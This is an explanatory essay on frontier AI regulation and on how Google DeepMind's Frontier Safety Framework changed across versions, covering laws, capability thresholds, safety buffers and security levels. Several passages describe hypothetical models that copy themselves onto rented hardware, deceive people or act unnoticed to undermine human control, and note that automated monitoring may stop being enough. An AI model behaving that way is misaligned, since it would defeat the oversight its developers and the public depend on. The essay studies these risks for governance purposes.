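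Enforcement at the border would also be difficult. An airport can turn away an aircraft, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a banned model to design a car's brakes. The paper acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods and said that export controls would have to develop further. Without some way to trace the AI behind a product, the import ban would depend largely on companies' honesty.

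Secrecy would be a problem even without international inspectors inside the companies, because the organisation would need to know a lot about the latest methods to write useful standards. A company that had found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power would not want its rivals to find out. States could recommend a standard without explaining why, though others might not trust them.

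The scheme also leaves out AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence use. Trager and colleagues put civilian AI first because arms control is slow and companies were doing most of the leading work. In 2022, US companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. But a state could avoid the standards by moving a project under military control, which may be the scheme's largest gap for the most dangerous systems.

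### The proposals and the law in December 2026

Several of the proposals now have counterparts in law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The EU's AI Act already places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

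| Proposal in the 2023 papers | Examples in the four laws |
|---|---|
| Registration of developers | New York, for large developers |
| Incident reports to regulators | New York, within 72 hours; California, within 15 days; also the EU |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California |
| Risk assessment and model testing | EU, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Independent audits | Illinois, every year from 2028 |
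| Licences to train or release a model | None |
| International certification of states | None |

The California terms come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit requirement comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that Anderljung and colleagues used as an example. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register and publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish information about their models. The revenue test protects small companies more directly than a computing limit alone would.

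The law defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Shevlane and colleagues were thinking of harm hundreds of times larger, but both their paper and the law cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control.

California and New York require companies to publish safety frameworks. If each company chooses its own limits, these frameworks are weaker than the common standards in the 2023 regulation paper. Independent audits, as in Illinois, can show whether a company kept its promises, but they are less useful if the promises were too modest.

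Enforcement is also milder than the paper's strongest option. New York's law requires a company to register, but not to get permission to train or release a model. Chip Dispatch reported that fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue, so a single fine would be a weak deterrent. The EU has a much stronger power, because it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but that still differs from requiring a licence beforehand.

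New York is still building its system. The state's attorney general announced a unit in November to enforce the law, while an office in the Department of Financial Services handles registration and incident reports, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Such a requirement would resemble the 2023 testing paper's advice to prepare a way to disable a dangerous model quickly.

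New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. This protects sensitive details, as Anderljung and colleagues recommended, but makes it harder for the public to judge companies and regulators. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Regulators elsewhere could then learn from an incident, but the public still would not see the reports.

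None of this shows that the papers caused the laws. The EU had already drafted its law when the papers appeared, and the testing and regulation papers both refer to it. Legislators could also have taken registration, audits and incident reports from finance, aviation or medicine, where they are familiar.

The international certification proposal has made the least progress. The EU restricts access to its market, but it judges each developer's conduct and does not certify the developer's home country. The EU Act also shares the proposal's largest gap, because it excludes AI sold only for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives the Act as the clearest example of this exclusion and reports similar exceptions in many other countries.

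## The Frontier Safety Framework at Google DeepMind

The 2023 testing paper left open which results should halt a model's training. Google DeepMind first answered this in May 2024 with version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt such a document, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 followed in February and September 2025. Version 3.1, from April 2026, is the newest on Google DeepMind's website.

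### Ho's place in the credits

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists eight developers, with Ho first, working under seven senior leaders, including Hassabis, Dafoe and Lue. Version 2.0 (2025) lists five developers, again with Ho first, under nine leaders. These credits are the clearest public record of his work inside the company.

Ho may come first in both lists only because of his surname. Version 1.0 lists Ho, Rohin Shah and Celine Smith, then starts again at Farquhar and continues alphabetically to van der Salm. In version 2.0, Ho, Smith and van der Salm come before Barnhart and Shah. Google probably put a leading group of three at the front each time and ordered each group by surname. If so, Ho was one of three main developers of both versions, a much larger role than his place on the regulation and testing papers can establish.

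Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no credits. The announcement of version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), names only its three authors. Ho may have worked on these versions, but there is no evidence either way, so the changes made after February 2025 cannot be attributed to him.

### Seven levels in four domains

The framework depends on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. To set them, Google's researchers asked how a model could cause severe harm in a given field, and then what minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 1.0 had seven levels.

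| Domain | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat |
| Biosecurity | Significantly help an expert develop a new biological threat |
| Cybersecurity | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations |
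| Cybersecurity | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, for example on national infrastructure |
| Machine learning research | Greatly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning research | Fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

All seven concerned misuse, including the one on autonomy. Google left it to a later version to cover the danger of an AI system acting against people on its own initiative.

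A model approaching a level would need two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect its weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Version 1.0 set out five grades of security, from ordinary industry practice to specialised hardware that prevents almost everyone from accessing the weights. Deployment measures limit what users can get from a released model. The highest of their four grades would prevent all access to a dangerous ability, which Google called an open research problem.

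Version 1.0 did not assign specific safeguards to each level. When a model approached a level, Google would write a response plan, but outsiders could not know in advance how strict it would be.

### The safety buffer

Google also planned to use early warning evaluations, tests meant to show that a model is nearing a Critical Capability Level. It aimed to run them each time a model's effective compute rose sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). Effective compute combines computing power, model size, data and improvements in algorithms into one measure. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

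The warning test has to be easier than the dangerous task. Google wanted tests that a model would pass while it still needed at least six times as much effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, to reach the dangerous capability level.

Suppose a model would reach one of the cyber levels at 600 units of effective compute. It should pass the warning test by the time it reaches 100 units. In the worst case, Google tests it at 99 units and sees no warning. The next test is due after a sixfold rise, at 594 units, and the model passes it, so the warning still comes in time. If Google waited for a tenfold rise instead, the next test would come at 990 units, far beyond the level.

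Fine-tuning works the same way. A model that would reach the level after nine months of fine-tuning should pass the warning test by month six. If Google tests it just before month six and finds nothing, the next test comes just before month nine.

The buffer guarantees a warning but not much time to act on it. A model at 594 units is 1 percent short of the level, so Google would have to stop training almost immediately. The larger problem is that nobody knows in advance that the model will reach the level at 600 units. Google has to guess which easier task a model will master at a sixth of the effective compute, and if an ability appears suddenly, the model could trigger the warning and reach the dangerous level at the same time.

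DeepMind had been working on this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a March 2024 paper that Ho co-wrote. The researchers tested whether Gemini 1.0 models could persuade and deceive people, carry out cyberattacks, spread copies of themselves, and reason about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. According to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), the team also explored ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and collected predictions from expert forecasters. Setting a buffer requires this kind of measurement because a failing result alone doesn't show whether the model nearly succeeded or got nowhere.

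Ho also co-wrote *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (April 2024), which described the company's wider safety testing.

### Version 2.0: security levels and safety cases

Version 2.0 filled the largest gap in the original by recommending a security level for each misuse level. It used a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher numbers mean protection against more capable attackers. Google recommended level 2 for models that could assist with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, level 3 for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. Google reasoned that someone who stole an automated AI researcher could soon build models with all the other dangerous abilities.

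Level 2 is modest for a model that could help cause mass casualties. In version 1.0, Google equated its first step above ordinary industry practice with roughly RAND level 3, although it cited an earlier RAND paper. Google defended the lower level for weapons by arguing that the poorly resourced attackers who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it, but a more capable thief could pass the weights on to them.

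Google also changed how it would approve a release. For any model that reached a misuse level, staff would build safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a reviewable argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. A corporate body would have to accept the safety case before general release, and staff would keep updating it afterwards. For a model that could help make a biological weapon, the case might combine evidence that the model refuses such requests, results from testers hired to break the safeguards, and an estimate of how much misuse the company's monitoring would catch. Version 1.0 had required safety cases only for its stricter grades of deployment safeguard.

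A safety case is more useful than a checklist because reviewers can challenge a weak step in the argument. But under version 2.0 of the framework, the company both writes and accepts the case.

The new version also dropped the autonomy domain and added an exploratory section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described automated monitoring as a first defence that would probably stop being enough as models improved.

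### Versions 3.0 and 3.1: wider coverage, looser definitions

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could use it to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. Google called the level exploratory because research on the subject was at an early stage.

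It also extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the levels for AI research. This matters because a model that automates research may do most of its work inside the company, where a review done only before public release would miss it.

Other changes in version 3.0 made the framework vaguer, such as the new wording of Google's threshold for accelerating AI research. In version 1.0, a model reached the threshold if it *could* significantly speed up research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 described a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. Since version 3.0, the threshold has described a model that "has been used" to do so, without giving a number. Read literally, this means a model reaches the threshold only after the acceleration has happened. Google may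 have made the change because it can observe its own rate of progress more easily than it can predict it, but strong security is most valuable before the acceleration happens.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". The first covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The second covers models with enough situational awareness and ability to act unnoticed that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. This second level replaced version 3.0's exploratory section on loss of control, which Google had called "illustrative only". Google now has to judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model at this level or uses it internally for high-risk work.

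The same update raised the recommended security for the misuse levels to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Possible measures include background checks, dedicated insider risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

### From pausing to comparing with rivals

Some of the most important changes are in what Google would do when a model is dangerous and the safeguards aren't ready.

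| Version | When Google tests | If safeguards are not ready | Who approves the plan or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Aims for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Puts work on hold or takes extra steps | Not stated |
| 2.0 | Regularly, and after exceptional jumps in ability | May put work on hold | Bodies such as three named councils |
| 3.0 | Before a new model's first outside release, and after material gains | No clause on pausing; the risk must be acceptable | An "appropriate governance function" |
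| 3.1 | As in 3.0, with a possible exemption for small, low-risk releases | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 |

In version 1.0, Google wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development", or take other measures, such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security. This committed Google to that result but let it choose measures other than a pause.

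Version 3.1 has no such sentence. It still makes release conditional on acceptable risk, so Google could still have to hold a model back. But when judging that risk, Google may now also consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If those are similarly capable and poorly protected, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

A similar comparison applies to security, where it affects training as well as release. A Google model might reach the cyber level while its weights have only level 2 protection, below the recommended 2+. If a rival protects a similar model no better, Google may judge its own security adequate and carry on.

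One reasonable argument for this is that an attacker who can already get help from one company's model gains little from a second, so strict limits on the second would burden honest users and protect almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

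But every company can use the same argument. If one releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can cite it to justify doing the same, and a third can cite both, so the standard falls without anyone deciding to lower it. Each extra model also gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to bypass. The comparison seems defensible for a model that adds almost nothing to what is freely available, but dangerous as a general rule for frontier companies, which set the standard for one another.

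Part of the idea was already in version 2.0. Stelling and colleagues are right that version 2.0 did not let Google use rivals' models to justify a release, but it did allow the comparison for security levels. It also had a broader escape clause, where Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google removed that clause in version 3.0. Other companies have moved in the same direction. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, though Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining why at length.

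Ho and his co-authors described this competitive pressure between states in 2023. The same pressure now exists between companies, and one company's framework can't remove it.

### What Google has reported about Gemini

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archive's summary of Google's document. The early warning tests are meant to produce such alerts, which require Google to assess how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and prepare a response.

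Google removed the sixfold buffer from the text in version 2.0, and in version 3.1 it defines alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. The alerts are still meant to give warning before the next round of tests, but outsiders can no longer check how early they come.

AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public. The framework allows for this kind of restricted release because Google considers the number of users when it judges a model's risk.

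Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. On that evidence, Google's models had not met the current definition of the acceleration level. They might have met the version 1.0 definition, which depended on what a model could do if a laboratory used it widely.

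### Criticisms that remain

In version 1.0, Google wrote repeatedly of what it aimed to do but never used the word "commit". It didn't tie safeguards to dangerous abilities, said little about internal use, and didn't promise to publish test results or let outsiders check them.

Google has dealt with several of these problems. It now recommends security levels, requires safety cases and covers high-risk internal use. It also publishes detailed results, as in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and the Argon report includes independent external testing for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation. Both practices go beyond version 3.1 of the framework, which still contains no general commitment to publish results or use outside testers.

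Stelling and colleagues, at the risk management organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework came fifth with 20 percent, slightly above the median of 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent. Google DeepMind did well on the range of risks it covers and on linking security to dangerous abilities, but its 12 percent for governance was the third-lowest score.

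These scores measure what companies put in writing, not how safely they behave, and cautious wording such as "may" lowers them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study is still useful for comparing rules on test frequency. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90 percent on this measure for a rule of testing every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. Google had published a very similar rule in 2024 and then dropped it.

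The GovAI reviewer was more favourable, calling version 3.1 a meaningful improvement because of its earlier thresholds and stronger security. Given GovAI's close ties to DeepMind, the reviewer's criticisms are probably more informative than the praise. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the reviewer points out that Google doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, or which tests would show that a model might undermine human control. Without those details, two careful teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

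The most serious remaining gap is the lack of clarity about who has authority over decisions. Version 2.0 named three councils that might review a response plan. Version 3.1 has a new section on governance, but the reviewer found nothing in it about who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. This gap matters more now that Google has moved DeepMind's responsibility unit into its global affairs organisation.

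The law gives Google little reason to be more specific. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company can largely avoid this legal risk by keeping its commitments vague.
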